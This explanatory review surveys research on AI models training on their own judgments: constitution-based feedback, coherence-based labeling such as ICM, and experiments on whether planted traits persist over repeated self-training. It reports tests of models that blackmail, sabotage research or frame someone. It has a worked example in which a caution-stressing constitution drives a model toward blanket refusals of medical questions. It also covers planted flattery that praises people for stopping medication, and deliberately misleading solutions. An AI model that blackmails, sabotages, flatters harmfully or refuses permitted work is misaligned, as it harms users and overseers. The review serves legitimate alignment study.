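Anthropic reported in January 2026 that Claude uses its current constitution to write training conversations and rank possible responses, and that these conversations and rankings can help train later versions. Earlier Claude models also commented on drafts and often supplied first-draft text, according to the acknowledgments in Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026). People wrote most of the document, but some of it comes from the models it helps train.

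*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes one such use at Anthropic. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 write conversations in which a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma. Claude then reread each conversation alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the response to fit the constitution better. The researchers tested models trained on the rewritten conversations in fictional scenarios that offered a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Leaving out the rewriting step raised the rate of misconduct from about 1% to 19%. The experiment shows that a model's reading of written principles can improve its conduct, but it used a single pass of writing and training, so it doesn't show where repeated passes would lead.

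### Young's account of why one round can help

Young (2026), in *Why Does RLAIF Work At All?*, proposes the latent value hypothesis to explain why a model can recognize better answers than it ordinarily gives. On this hypothesis, the model learns more about values in pretraining than it uses in its ordinary answers. The constitution brings this knowledge into the model's comparisons, and training carries it over into its answers.

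The mathematical version represents each response as a vector h, a list of numbers describing its features. Three directions in the space of features matter:

- v\* is the direction of true value. A response's true value is h · v\* plus random noise.
- w is the generation direction. The model's log-probability for a response is h · w plus a constant that depends on the prompt.
- v_c is the direction that constitution c activates. The judge's score for a response is h · v_c, and the judge prefers one response to another with probability σ(difference in scores).

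Preference training with a KL penalty of strength β, and the base model as reference, adds the judge's score divided by β to each log-probability. The generation direction therefore changes from

w to w + λv_c, where λ = 1/β

For small λ, the average true value of the model's responses changes by about

λ · (covariance of true value and the judge's score)

where the covariance runs over the model's own responses. One small round helps exactly when this covariance is positive. If the features vary equally and independently, the condition is that v_c and v\* lie less than 90 degrees apart.

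Young illustrates this in two dimensions, with v\* = (1, 0), w = (0.1, 0.995) and v_c = (0.95, 0.31). The cosine of the angle between w and v\* is 0.1, so the base model's generation direction is almost unrelated to true value. With λ = 1, one round moves the generation direction to (1.05, 1.305) and raises the cosine to 0.63.

Young argues that the judge should be much better aimed than the generator because the constitution's questions are directly about values. Only a small share of pretraining text concerns values, so on this argument predicting text gives w only a small component along v\*. But the argument assumes that the constitution's direction is nearly right. Young reports no new experiments and relies on indirect evidence. For example, other researchers have found that a single direction controls whether chat models refuse requests, and that this direction already exists in base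 models. Another team found that AI feedback from smaller models worked less well.

### The ceiling, and constitutions that do harm

The judge can use only what the model's features capture. Let ρ be the correlation between a response's true value and the part of that value the features encode. Young proves that when the judge chooses between two responses, even a perfectly aimed constitution achieves only a fraction ρ of the average gain possible for a judge that saw the true values. At ρ = 0.8, even the best constitution loses a fifth of that gain. Larger models may encode values better, which would raise ρ. Separately, even if a model encodes values perfectly, there may be no wording that activates the right direction.

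A constitution can also make the model worse. In the two-dimensional example, a constitution that activates (−0.8, 0.6) moves the cosine from 0.1 to −0.40 in one round. Young proves that such constitutions exist by assuming that some prompt can activate a direction opposed to v\*, which is close to assuming the conclusion. In practice, a well-meant instruction to be authentic or to avoid preaching might activate a harmful direction without anyone noticing.

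With several values, most judge directions improve some values and worsen others. If the directions for helpfulness and harmlessness are 120 degrees apart and features vary equally, only a 60-degree range of judge directions improves both.

### Many rounds with a steady judge

Young analyzes one round and leaves repeated rounds to future work. The results that follow are a derivation from Young's equations, not findings of the paper. Suppose the newest model serves as the reference in each round, and the constitution always activates the same v_c. After t rounds, the generation direction is

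w_t = w_0 + tλv_c

The judge's contribution keeps growing while w_0 stays the same size, so the direction turns toward v_c. In Young's example, with λ = 1, its cosine with v\* is 0.63 after one round, 0.78 after two and 0.89 after five, and it approaches 0.95, the cosine between v_c and v\*. With the harmful constitution, it approaches −0.8.

The model's initial answering habits don't affect this limit, and neither do seed labels that only changed those habits. The base model still matters, because v_c depends on how that model represents the constitution's words. Two base models that represent "avoid harm" differently could reach different limits from the same constitution.

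Repeating the training changes the result only because the reference model changes between rounds. If the base model remains the reference and the judge is steady, every round has the same solution, w_0 + λv_c, and the cosine stays at 0.63.

Young suggests that with a steady v_c, alignment would improve monotonically until it reached the ceiling. The equations don't guarantee this, because the covariance that determines whether a round improves alignment can change sign as the mix of responses changes. Suppose a constitution stresses caution, and the model has three ways to answer a medical question.

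| Answer | Starting share | Judge's score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless answer | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Useful answer with a warning | 49% | 1 | 1 |
| Blanket refusal | 1% | 2 | −1 |

At λ = 1, the average true value rises from 0.48 to 0.66 in the first round, because the useful answer displaces the careless one. It then falls to −0.50 by the fifth round and approaches −1 as refusals take over, so a designer who checked only the first round would miss the decline.

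Values with a best amount, such as assertiveness, create a similar problem. Young acknowledges that no single direction can represent them. A steady judge that rewards more assertiveness keeps rewarding increases after the model has passed the best amount.

### A judge that shares the model's habits

A judge that shares the model's weights may also favor answers to which the model assigns high probability. To include this preference, let the judge's direction in round t be v_c + μw_t, where μ measures the preference's strength. Since h · w_t is the log-probability up to a constant, this judge adds μ times the model's confidence to the constitution's score. With v_c = 0 and μ = 1, the loop reduces to the one that rewards confidence alone.

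If the newest model is again the reference, one round gives

w_{t+1} = (1 + λμ) · w_t + λv_c

and after t rounds

w_t = (1 + λμ)^t · (w_0 + v_c/μ) − v_c/μ

For positive μ, the first term eventually dominates, so the limiting direction is v_c + μw_0, which still includes the starting direction. The table gives the cosine with v\* in Young's example, at λ = 1.

| Rounds | μ = 0 | μ = 0.2 | μ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
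| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| Limit | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.63 |

Smaller training steps don't help, because the limiting direction doesn't depend on λ. With a judge whose self-preference is μ, the model ends up with the direction it would have after 1/(λμ) rounds with a steady judge. At μ = 1 and λ = 1 that is a single round, so later rounds only make the model more certain. The same effect limits the damage from a bad constitution. With the harmful direction (−0.8, 0.6) and μ = 1, the cosine ends at −0.40 instead of −0.8.

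For individual answers, the loop ends with whichever response has the highest value of

constitution's score + μ · log(initial probability)

In the earlier example of the friend with a weak business plan, suppose the model either praises the plan or names its flaws. Under the constitution, naming flaws scores 1 point higher than praise. With μ = 1, the two outcomes have separate basins of attraction, with the boundary at a starting share of 73% praise. A model that starts at 80% praise ends up always praising, while one that starts at 70% ends up always naming flaws, so seed labels that lower praise from 80% to 70% would reverse the endpoint. With μ = 0.2, the model ends up always praising only if it starts above 99.3% praise. With μ = 0, it always ends up naming flaws, provided that answer has some probability at the start.

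Anchoring the loop to the base model preserves even more of the starting weights. If the reference is always the base model and λμ is below 1, the loop settles at (w_0 + λv_c)/(1 − λμ), which has the same direction as the result of a single round with a steady judge. In Young's example, the cosine is then 0.63 at μ = 0.2, compared with 0.89 when the reference moves. If λμ is above 1, the penalty can't stop the weights from growing, and their direction again approaches v_c + μw_0.

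The judge might also change for reasons unrelated to the model's habits. Young mentions that retraining might shift which direction the constitution activates. If this drift stops after some rounds, the early readings of the constitution contribute a fixed amount to w_t, while the final reading's contribution grows without limit, so the model ends up aligned with the final reading, whatever it is.

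Nobody seems to have measured μ in a loop that trains on written principles. Kutasov and colleagues offer a hint that a judge can share its model's blind spots. They generated tens of thousands of scenarios resembling their misconduct tests, then trained on about 10,000 conversations in which a prompted language model had found no misconduct. This lowered the misconduct rate from 22% to 15%. Filtering with their usual preference model worked even less well, and they suspect that this model, which was "similar to Claude itself", was poor at judging how to behave in such situations. The cause could be self-preference or just a badly aimed v_c, and the experiment can't distinguish between them.

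### When the principles say too little

Young's model assumes that a constitution activates a definite direction, but vague principles leave the judge to supply one. *Self-CTRL* (2026) trains models so that their behavior matches the principles they report. In its constitutional experiments, models often drifted toward reporting the same general principles for every kind of request. These principles sounded reasonable but ruled out almost no behavior, so a model that reached this fixed point was hardly constrained by it.

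The researchers responded by asking for specific criteria for refusing a request. They also replaced the single judge with several that had different priors, because one judge's prior could determine whether "be safe" meant refusing almost everything. It was still hard to make the judges apply the stated rule instead of their own view of a good response. When a judge applies its own view, part of v_c in the derivation comes from the judge's training and not from the text.

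Revising the criteria between rounds can help when there are correct answers to check against. *LegalEvolver* (2026) trained a model over three rounds to predict the charge, the applicable law and the prison term in criminal cases. The gains shrank in later rounds when the written criteria stayed fixed, but accuracy kept improving when the criteria were revised based on the updated model's attempts.

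*Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) tests a model that writes its own scoring criteria and applies them. It succeeded on 72.3% of tasks, close to the 73.1% it achieved with an outside model as judge. Training it to write criteria that matched verified successes and failures raised the figure to 74.8%. Rewarding it only for criteria that spread the scores apart made results worse. In both projects, verified outcomes show whether a new standard is better than the old one, but a model learning contested values has no such check.

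### A self-judged moral tournament

The closest experiment to a self-judging value learner comes from Google DeepMind. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, trained Gemma-4 4B, a small language model, to argue about moral dilemmas and judge its own arguments. They extracted 185 dilemmas from four novels, including *Les Misérables* and *Pride and Prejudice*, and kept the 156 in which a logic solver confirmed that a character could fulfill either of two duties but not both. They paired each dilemma with five ethical frameworks, such as utilitarianism and care ethics, and the model argued from the one it was assigned.

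For every prompt, the model wrote eight answers and compared all 28 pairs in both orders. If reversing the order changed the preferred answer, the comparison counted as a tie. The model judged the answers against a written list of 15 aspects of argument quality, such as whether the premises are relevant and whether the argument rebuts likely objections. The judge shared the policy's weights, so it changed at every training step.

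The authors then compared the model before and after training on moral tests that it hadn't trained on.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Sides with the narrator from both sides of a conflict | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became more consistent, but its judgment did not improve. Its sycophancy, measured by how often it sided with whoever told the story, stayed about the same, and its accuracy on fables fell by 3.1 points. That drop is small, but its 95% confidence interval (1.5 to 4.8 points) excludes zero.

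Poor judgment of arguments doesn't explain this result. On arguments written by people, the untrained judge picked the one that human raters preferred in 78.5% of the pairs it could resolve, and in 93.3% where the human preference was strongest. But good arguments and correct moral verdicts are different targets, so in Young's terms, v_c can point toward good arguments and have little or no component along correct verdicts.

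The reward did select a style of speaking. Answers used "must" and "should" far more often and made fewer concessions, and the judge's reward favored those two words more than any other stylistic feature measured. The shift was mostly in the same direction under all five frameworks, so it doesn't amount to adopting one moral theory. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts takes the easiest premise available, which is the one in the user's question.

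Four worked examples in the prompt, with no training, cut order-dependent verdicts further, to 2.1%, but raised acceptance of the user's framing to 29.0%. The model could therefore already answer decisively, which fits Young's idea that feedback brings out what a model learned in pretraining. The results also show that what feedback brings out need not be good judgment.

Training also changed the judge. The share of pairs of human-written arguments it left unresolved, either by declaring a tie or by changing its preference when the order changed, rose from 33.5% to 47.3%. On the 6,433 pairs it resolved both before and after training, it agreed with human raters about as often as before (82.4% before, 82.2% after). In the linear model, this looks more like v_c weakening than changing direction.

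A loop could reach a fixed point because the judge has grown less decisive, without the model having settled on any values. Unresolved pairs count as ties, so a judge that resolved nothing would give every answer the same reward. Training would then be driven only by the length penalty and the KL penalty, which pulls the policy back toward the starting model. The experiment didn't get near that point, though the share of unresolved pairs might differ on the model's own arguments.

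Two passes through the dilemmas, or 48 training steps, are too few to locate an endpoint. The style was still changing between the first pass and the second. The KL penalty used β = 0.02, so if the rewards are on the linear model's scale, the penalty would counteract a judge's self-favoring only for μ below 0.02. Over 48 steps, even a loop with a larger μ might look stable.

The experiment also can't show whether self-judging caused the changes. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues note that they didn't compare it with a fixed judge, so rewarding argument quality might produce the same style whoever did the judging. They also trained two variants, one on synthetic dilemmas and one that also applied the reward to the model's private reasoning. Both became more consistent without a matching gain in moral judgment. But they ran each version only once, and all three versions, including the original,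 began from the same model, so it's unknown whether a different starting model would have led to different values.

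## Choosing labels for mutual coherence

Another group of methods scores a whole set of labels at once and looks for the set whose members best predict one another. These methods use the pretrained model to measure the fit, so they need no human labels. In theory, the result need not depend on the starting labels, but in practice it may, because quite different sets of labels may fit together about equally well and a search of realistic length may never get from one to another.

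Language models' moral judgments could be much more coherent. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) found that a model's answers to variants of one dilemma contradicted each other in up to 78% of comparisons, even when the model argued from a single ethical theory.

### A search for labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced a method called Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). It labels claims true or false, such as "honesty is more harmless than lying", and gives each set of labels the score

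α · (mutual predictability) − (number of contradictions)

To measure mutual predictability, ICM hides one label, shows the model all the other labeled claims as examples, and records the model's log-probability for the hidden label. It repeats this for every label and adds up the log-probabilities. A contradiction is a pair of labels that can't both be right, such as "true" for both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A". The weight α starts at 50.

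The search runs as follows.

1. Choose about eight claims, label them at random and resolve any contradictions.
2. Pick another claim, which may already have a label, and give it the label the model finds most likely given the rest.
3. If this creates a contradiction, try the consistent ways of labeling the two claims and keep the one with the highest score.
4. Accept the change if the total score rises. If the score falls by Δ, accept the change with probability exp(−Δ/T), where the temperature T starts at 10 and falls as the search goes on.
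5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, which takes about two to four attempts per claim, then fine-tune the model on the finished labels.

Step 4 borrows from simulated annealing, an optimization method that accepts some bad moves early on so that the search can leave a poor region. A change that lowers the summed log-probability by 0.1 lowers the score by 5. The search accepts such a change with 61% probability at the first step but only about 2% at the thousandth.

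The search includes a contradiction check because a set in which every claim has the same label is also highly predictable. When Wen and colleagues ran the search without the check on a task about which of two replies is more helpful and harmless, it almost always ended with every claim labeled the same.

With the check in place, models fine-tuned on ICM's labels did about as well as models fine-tuned on correct labels. The ICM-trained models scored 77.0% against 78.1% at judging solutions to mathematics problems, and 90.9% against 92.0% at spotting common misconceptions. On helpfulness and harmlessness, they scored 68.0%, compared with 65.5% for models trained on crowdworkers' labels.

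A version for longer texts is closer to an ordinary self-labeling loop. The model labels all the data, and the program splits the data into parts. For each part, the program trains a model on the other parts and uses that model to relabel the part left out. Wen and colleagues used this version to train a reward model for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. The assistant scored about as well on average as one trained with human labels.

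### How much the first labels matter

ICM starts from eight randomly labeled examples instead of seed data. On the misconceptions task, Wen and colleagues also tried starting from eight correct labels and from eight wrong ones. Random labels led to about the same average accuracy as correct labels, and wrong labels lowered it only moderately. The search can correct a few bad labels, but it often got stuck when they labeled the entire dataset at random before starting, which left thousands of bad labels to correct.

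Randomly labeled examples work because they show what the task is more than which answers are correct. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues just put a few randomly labeled examples in the prompt and recovered 53–93% of the accuracy gap between using no examples and using many correctly labeled ones. They recovered 83–100% with a simple method that reused the model's predictions as the next examples and removed contradictions between rounds.

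Shrivastava and colleagues' work also weakens the evidence that ICM corrects a bad start. On the misconceptions task, ICM's consistency rule uses the correct labels to decide which answers must share a label, so one obvious answer can determine the labels of all the others to the same question. When they ran the published code on the helpfulness task with the same settings as the original experiments, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had labeled all 256 examples. Other researchers told them of similar problems.

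ICM also can't find a value that the model has no basis for predicting. Wen and colleagues imagined a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, but prompted the model only to choose the better of two poems. ICM did no better than chance. To teach such a preference, the designers would have to describe it or supply labels.

### Coherence as joint probability

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of its joint probability under the pretrained model:

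log P(answer 1) + log P(answer 2 | answer 1) + log P(answer 3 | answers 1 and 2) + …

For a Bayesian learner, the order of the questions doesn't affect the total. Language models meet this condition only approximately.

Their example asks which sauce a person uses on burgers and which on fries. The model gives the combinations these probabilities:

| | Burger: mayo | Burger: mustard | Burger: other |
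|---|---|---|---|
| Fries: mayo | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Fries: ketchup | 0 | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| Fries: other | 0 | 0.175 | 0.175 |

Mayo is the least likely answer for each food, at 0.30 against 0.35 for each alternative, so a model that answered the questions separately would never choose it. But mayo on both has a joint probability of 0.30, and no other combination exceeds 0.175, which makes this pair of answers the most coherent. Choosing labels for coherence can therefore replace the model's most probable answer to every question, whereas rewarding its confidence in each answer separately would not.

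With many questions, there are too many combinations of answers to compare, so Qiu and colleagues use Gibbs sampling, a standard method that changes one answer at a time. It picks a question at random and draws a new answer, given the current answers to all the others. Before each draw, it raises the probabilities to a power β and rescales them.

Their convergence theorem requires ergodicity, which means that single changes with positive probability can lead from any set of answers to any other. In that case, the share of time the sampler spends on each set approaches

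(joint probability of the set)^β / (sum of the same quantity over all sets)

The first answers don't appear in this formula, so their influence eventually vanishes. Every probability in the formula comes from the pretrained model, so a different pretrained model could rank the same sets of answers differently and lead to a different limit.

At β = 1, the sampler converges to the pretrained model's joint distribution, much as chains of Bayesian learners return to their prior. In the sauce example, it would spend 30% of its time on mayo for both foods. Raising β sharpens the distribution over whole sets of answers, so this share rises to 79% at β = 5 and 98% at β = 10.

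### Why a finite search can stay near its start

The zeros in the sauce table violate the ergodicity condition. A sampler that starts with mustard and ketchup can reach mayo on both foods only through a combination with probability zero, so it never gets there. If those zeros were 0.001 (and each 0.175 were 0.174), the theorem would apply. The sampler would then need about 700 updates on average to reach mayo on both foods at β = 1, but more than 600 billion at β = 5, because the same power that favors the most coherent combination makes the step towards it extremely unlikely.

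Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that low temperatures (high values of β) can make the sampler slow to explore. They recommend a moderate β and stopping early. With those settings, the first answers may still affect the result.

They tested the method with a small Llama model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Each run used 100 problems. In every round, a random quarter of the current answers served as examples while the model answered the other 75 problems again. Over 40 rounds, average accuracy across 100 runs rose from 24.9% to 35.6%. Accuracy in each run's best round averaged 45.9%, and that round was, on average, round 20.

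The drop from 45.9% to 35.6% could come entirely from averaging each run's best round, which is partly its luckiest. If accuracy only fluctuated around 35.6%, with independent errors on 100 problems, the best of 40 rounds would average about 46%. The drop might instead mean that the runs went too far, with coherence still rising after accuracy had begun to fall, but they didn't share a peak near round 20. The reported standard error implies that the best rounds had a standard deviation of about 16 rounds, wider than if they had been spread evenly over the whole run.

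A repeat of the experiment supports chance as the explanation. Accuracy averaged across runs peaked at 45.7% in round 30 and ended at 44.9%, although each run's best round averaged 56.2%. Accuracy on 200 problems outside the loop rose from 30.5% to 38.1%. Going too far is still a risk, since Qiu and colleagues saw some early runs collapse and some answers become unnatural after many rounds.

The experiment doesn't test whether the initial answers lose their influence. To prevent collapse, Qiu and colleagues sampled each new answer from a prompt containing either the current examples or the initial ones, chosen with equal probability. This keeps the initial answers in use in every round, so the convergence theorem doesn't cover the procedure.

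### Moral judgments without human labels

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) applied ICM to moral questions with four base models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. They first used 2,024 items from Norm Bank, a collection of crowdworkers' judgments about everyday conduct, such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice. ICM's labels agreed with the crowdworkers at least 81% of the time for every model. The chat versions of the same models agreed less often, even when their prompts included many human-labeled examples.

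Results on a second benchmark, ETHICS, depended on the kind of question. On questions about everyday right and wrong, ICM raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 65% to 86% and Mistral 7B's from 67% to 96%. On utilitarian questions, which ask the model to pick the more pleasant of two situations, ICM raised Llama from 52% and Mistral from 49%, both to only 60%. The largest model improved from 76% to 82% on these questions. Alizadeh and colleagues suggest that the models find it harder to weigh outcomes.

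They also tested whether the models affirm 38 human rights for 213 groups of people. Base models failed on 11.97% of statements and chat models on 9.85%, compared with 4.1% for ICM. This result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the test counts affirming the right as correct for every group. Labeling every statement "true" would therefore earn a perfect score, and mutual predictability already favors uniform labels. Some of the failures may also be about facts rather than values, since errors were much less common when a statement said that a group should have a right than when it said that the group has it.

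Agreement with crowd labels shows that the model's most coherent labels resemble common opinion among the people who labeled the data. Norm Bank is meant as a record of participants' views rather than a moral standard. The short scenarios in ETHICS came from workers in the United States, Canada and Britain, and the dataset excludes items on which raters disagreed, so high agreement on the remaining items is weak evidence about contested questions. A model trained on text from a society that accepted some injustice might agree just as well with crowd labels from that society.

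The study also leaves open whether the endpoint depends on the starting point, since two runs with the same accuracy could err on different questions. Greater consistency also doesn't guarantee better judgment, as the self-judged moral tournament showed.

### Several labelings can fit together

The main objection to these methods is that coherence doesn't identify a single set of labels. Contrast-consistent search, an earlier method introduced in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye et al., 2022), has this problem. It looks for a direction in a model's internal activity that assigns the "yes" and "no" answers to a question probabilities that add up to 1. Truth has this property, but *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2023) proved that arbitrary features have it too. For example, a classifier is perfectly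 consistent if it gives "yes" a probability of 1 and "no" a probability of 0 whenever the question mentions a dog, and the reverse otherwise.

ICM's contradiction check has a similar gap. When claims come in opposed pairs, one true and one false, reversing every label creates no contradiction, so Wen and colleagues rely on mutual predictability to rule out the reversed set. In their example, the model assigns a higher probability to honesty and correct code both being the more harmless options than to lying and cheating on software tests both being the more harmless ones.

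This preference may have almost no effect on ICM's score when there are many labels. Suppose a Bayesian model gives a 95% probability to the rule that "true" marks the more honest act, and 5% to the reverse. Under either rule, each label fits with probability 0.9. Compare a set of 20 labels that all fit the ordinary rule with a set of 20 that all fit the reversed rule. The joint probability of the ordinary set is 19 times that of the reversed set. But in both sets, when one label is hidden, the other 19 are enough to identify the rule, so the hidden label has a probability of about 0.9 and the two sets have practically the same mutual predictability.

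Qiu and colleagues argue that joint probability and mutual predictability favor nearly the same answers once extra examples barely change the model's predictions. The example is an exception because only joint probability retains the model's initial preference for the ordinary rule, even though the model's predictions settle after a few labels.

Even a sampler that uses joint probability could take a long time to correct a reversed start. It would need about 110,000 updates on average to get from the reversed set to the ordinary one at β = 1, and about four trillion at β = 2. Qiu and colleagues' mathematics runs made about 3,000 updates each.

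Real language models are probably harder to reverse than the Bayesian model in the example, because they have learned the ordinary meaning of "true" from an enormous amount of text. After eight wrong labels, the Bayesian model would favor the reversed rule by more than two million to one, whereas ICM recovered from the same number with only a moderate loss.

A more likely rival is another concept that is easier for the model to detect than the intended one. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava et al., 2026) tested this with political statements labelled separately for factual accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt was about accuracy, almost every method still produced labels that matched political leaning more closely. On mathematics problems, most methods lost over 10 percentage points of accuracy when the prompt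 mentioned that a character agreed with one of the solutions. Changing the tense of a solution, a less noticeable feature, usually reduced accuracy by less than 2 points.

Canavan and colleagues didn't run ICM itself. The closest method they tested reuses the model's predictions as examples, and it had produced labels about as accurate as ICM's with much less computation. They also mixed mathematics problems with political opinions that have no agreed answer. All the unsupervised methods labeled the opinions with nearly as much confidence as the mathematics problems, so a high-confidence label doesn't show that a question has a settled answer.

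The rival can also be a style. Qiu and colleagues ran their sampler on 12 scientific questions and 4 emotional ones, using Claude 3.5 Haiku. The scientific answers gradually took on the style of the emotional ones, until the model described photosynthesis as "a sacred invitation". They chose this example because the effect was especially clear, and two other setups gave less consistent results. Still, the example shows that the style of a minority of the answers can spread to the whole set.

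### Replies to the objection

Qiu and colleagues reply that the pretrained model already rules out most sets of answers that are coherent but false, because those sets conflict with what it learned from its training text. This requires the true set of answers to be more coherent than an average set drawn from the model. Qiu and colleagues accept that otherwise the search may settle on a coherent but false set. People disagree about which answers to moral questions are true, so nobody can check this condition for moral questions without first taking a side.

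They also argue that false ideologies usually turn out to be incoherent, citing the conflict between slavery and universal human rights. But a person could resolve that conflict either by rejecting slavery or by denying that the rights are universal. Both revisions restore coherence, so the search favors whichever is more probable under the pretrained model.

An experiment on deception gives their reply some support. Qiu and colleagues had GPT-5 write honest and deliberately misleading solutions to groups of related mathematics problems, and a much weaker model scored them. The weak model gave the misleading solutions higher probabilities when it scored them directly, but the honest ones scored higher on how much the solutions in a group helped predict one another. False answers may therefore be harder to fit together than true ones, at least in mathematics, where each correct result constrains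 many others. But a consistently partisan set of moral verdicts might fit together just as well as an impartial one.

Designers can also combine several methods or add some human labels. Canavan and colleagues tried averaging many unsupervised classifiers, and training on easy labeled questions together with hard unlabeled ones. Both helped in some cases, but neither was reliable.

Seed labels can determine which of the rival sets the search selects if the designers keep them in every prompt. In the example with 20 labels, two retained seed labels that fit the reversed rule would make the reversed set more than four times as probable as the ordinary one. This influence doesn't fade, as in other loops that retain their seed labels. But seed labels can't distinguish between two concepts that agree on every seed case. If the approved answer in each case is both the fairer one and the one favored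 by a particular political party, the search could match every seed label and still learn the party's views.

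## Experiments on whether a starting value lasts

Some of the loops described so far erase the influence of the seed labels and others preserve it, so only experiments can show which kind the training of a real language model resembles. In the most direct experiments, Roe and colleagues planted traits in language models with small sets of examples, then repeatedly trained the models on their own output. Most traits either stayed about as strong or faded. Other researchers have compared the effect of the starting data with that of the base model, mostly in a single pass of training.

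### Seven planted traits

The traits were superstitious optimism, flattery, mystical bliss, hopelessness, contempt for humanity, pessimism about shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, and "misalignment", which here meant reckless financial advice. Roe and colleagues tested each model on 12 questions that left room for the trait without asking for it, such as a request for advice before a job interview. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the answers from 1 to 100 for the strength of the trait and, separately, for whether they made sense. A trait counted as growing if its score in the fourth cycle or later was at least 15 points above the seeded model's.

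The experiments used three kinds of training: supervised fine-tuning on the models' own answers to people seeking advice, preference training, and document training. In document training, the models learned from free text they had written after a neutral opening, such as a headline about a science competition.

Supervised fine-tuning kept the score for mystical bliss roughly level when each cycle used enough data (250 or 1,000 answers), and with enough seed examples the trait lasted for at least 20 cycles. Over that span the loop behaves much like the copying loop, in which every level of a trait is a fixed point. The trait might still fade later, since large samples only slow a Bayesian learner's return to its prior.

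Small training sets gave erratic results. In one case, superstitious optimism climbed to nearly the maximum score with 24 seed examples but had almost vanished by the sixth cycle with 26. In document training, the trait grew in 12 of 270 trials: five for bliss, five for pessimism about Nvidia and two for reckless advice. In the clearest of these cases, the trait grew when each cycle used 30 documents but stayed level or faded when it used 50.

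A high score didn't always mean the model held the value more strongly. The model that scored near the maximum for superstitious optimism mostly produced strings of lucky emojis. Models that grew more hopeless ended up repeating "I'm sorry" or echoing the question. Flattery was the exception, because the answers stayed fluent while praising people for maxing out their credit cards or stopping their medication.

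When Roe and colleagues repeated supervised runs and changed only the later random draws, the trait grew in 43 of the 170 repeats, and in 36 of those 43 the trait was hopelessness. When they also retrained the seeded model, the trait grew in only 1 of 170.

Much of that difference probably comes from the initial seeding rather than the loop. For hopelessness, increasing the number of seed examples from 14 to 16 raised the seeded model's score from about 5 to about 40, and two more examples raised it above 80. Near such a steep threshold, retraining on the same examples with a new random seed often produces a model without the trait, so later cycles have nothing to strengthen.

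These supervised and document loops had no judge choosing among the answers. A judge can reverse a planted trait. In the July 2026 forecasting experiment, a rule that favored cautious answers reversed a model's preference for risk.

### Continuing from the last model or restarting

The starting value grew reliably in only one design, preference training that continued from the previous cycle's model. In that design, bliss and superstitious optimism grew strongly, contempt for humanity grew moderately, and reckless advice grew very little. Restarting each cycle from the initial model mostly prevented this growth.

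The method was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. Roe and colleagues took the preferred answers from the latest model and the rejected ones from the initial model. They don't derive where this leads, but the DPO loss has an exact solution. With unlimited data and complete training, one cycle gives

log π_new(y) = log π_start(y) + (1/β) · [log π_latest(y) − log π_initial(y)] + constant

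where π_start is the model from which the cycle begins, which also serves as the reference. The bracket measures how far the latest model has already moved from the initial one, so each cycle pushes further in the direction of the planted trait.

Each cycle multiplies the model's distance from the initial model by 1 + 1/β if it starts from the latest model, or by 1/β if it starts from the initial model. Roe and colleagues used values of β from 0.025 to 0.4, for which both factors are above 1, so complete training should have strengthened the trait in both designs.

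Training in these experiments was far from complete. Each cycle usually made one pass through at most 160 pairs, with small updates, which limits how far a model can move. Suppose a model shows a trait in 5% of its answers, and one cycle can raise the trait's log-odds by at most 1. If each cycle continues from the latest model, the trait can appear in up to 13% of answers after one cycle, 51% after three and 89% after five. If each cycle restarts from the original model, the share never rises above 13%.

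Two further results fit this account. Restarted training did strengthen a trait when Roe and colleagues combined a constant learning rate with a large dataset, but the scores stopped rising after the second cycle. A larger step would raise the ceiling without removing it. They also took the rejected answers from the model two cycles back instead of from the initial model. Each cycle then roughly repeated the previous cycle's change, and the trait again grew reliably.

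Roe and colleagues conclude that growth most likely comes from continual training. Their comparison runs suggest that continual training isn't enough without the contrast between preferred and rejected answers. When they ran document training without restarts, no trait grew. In supervised fine-tuning, hopelessness grew in 16 of 30 repeats when each cycle continued from the last model and in 20 of 30 when it restarted. Training a model to imitate its predecessor's answers doesn't push it beyond them, whichever weights it starts from.

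*Break Step* (2026) gives similar evidence for one model, StableLM-2-1.6B. After three rounds of training on its own text, a chain that continued from the previous model produced text as varied and as predictable as a restarted chain's. In the same experiments, part of the apparent collapse in some models disappeared when each round drew fresh random numbers instead of reusing the same ones. A loop that reuses its random seed can therefore seem strongly attracted to one endpoint when it is partly amplifying the same noise each round.

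Restarting also makes an experiment easier to interpret, which is one reason Guo and colleagues did it. If a seed value lasts despite the restarts, it must have survived in the generated text. If training instead continues from the last model, the value may also survive in the weights, and the outcome alone doesn't show whether the text or the weights preserved it.

### Biases that grew without preference training

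Roe and colleagues suggest that model collapse partly protects against growing traits, because a model that becomes extreme usually stops making sense as well. The GPT-2 experiment in *Bias Amplification* (2025) conflicts with this suggestion, because the model's political bias kept growing even when countermeasures reduced collapse.

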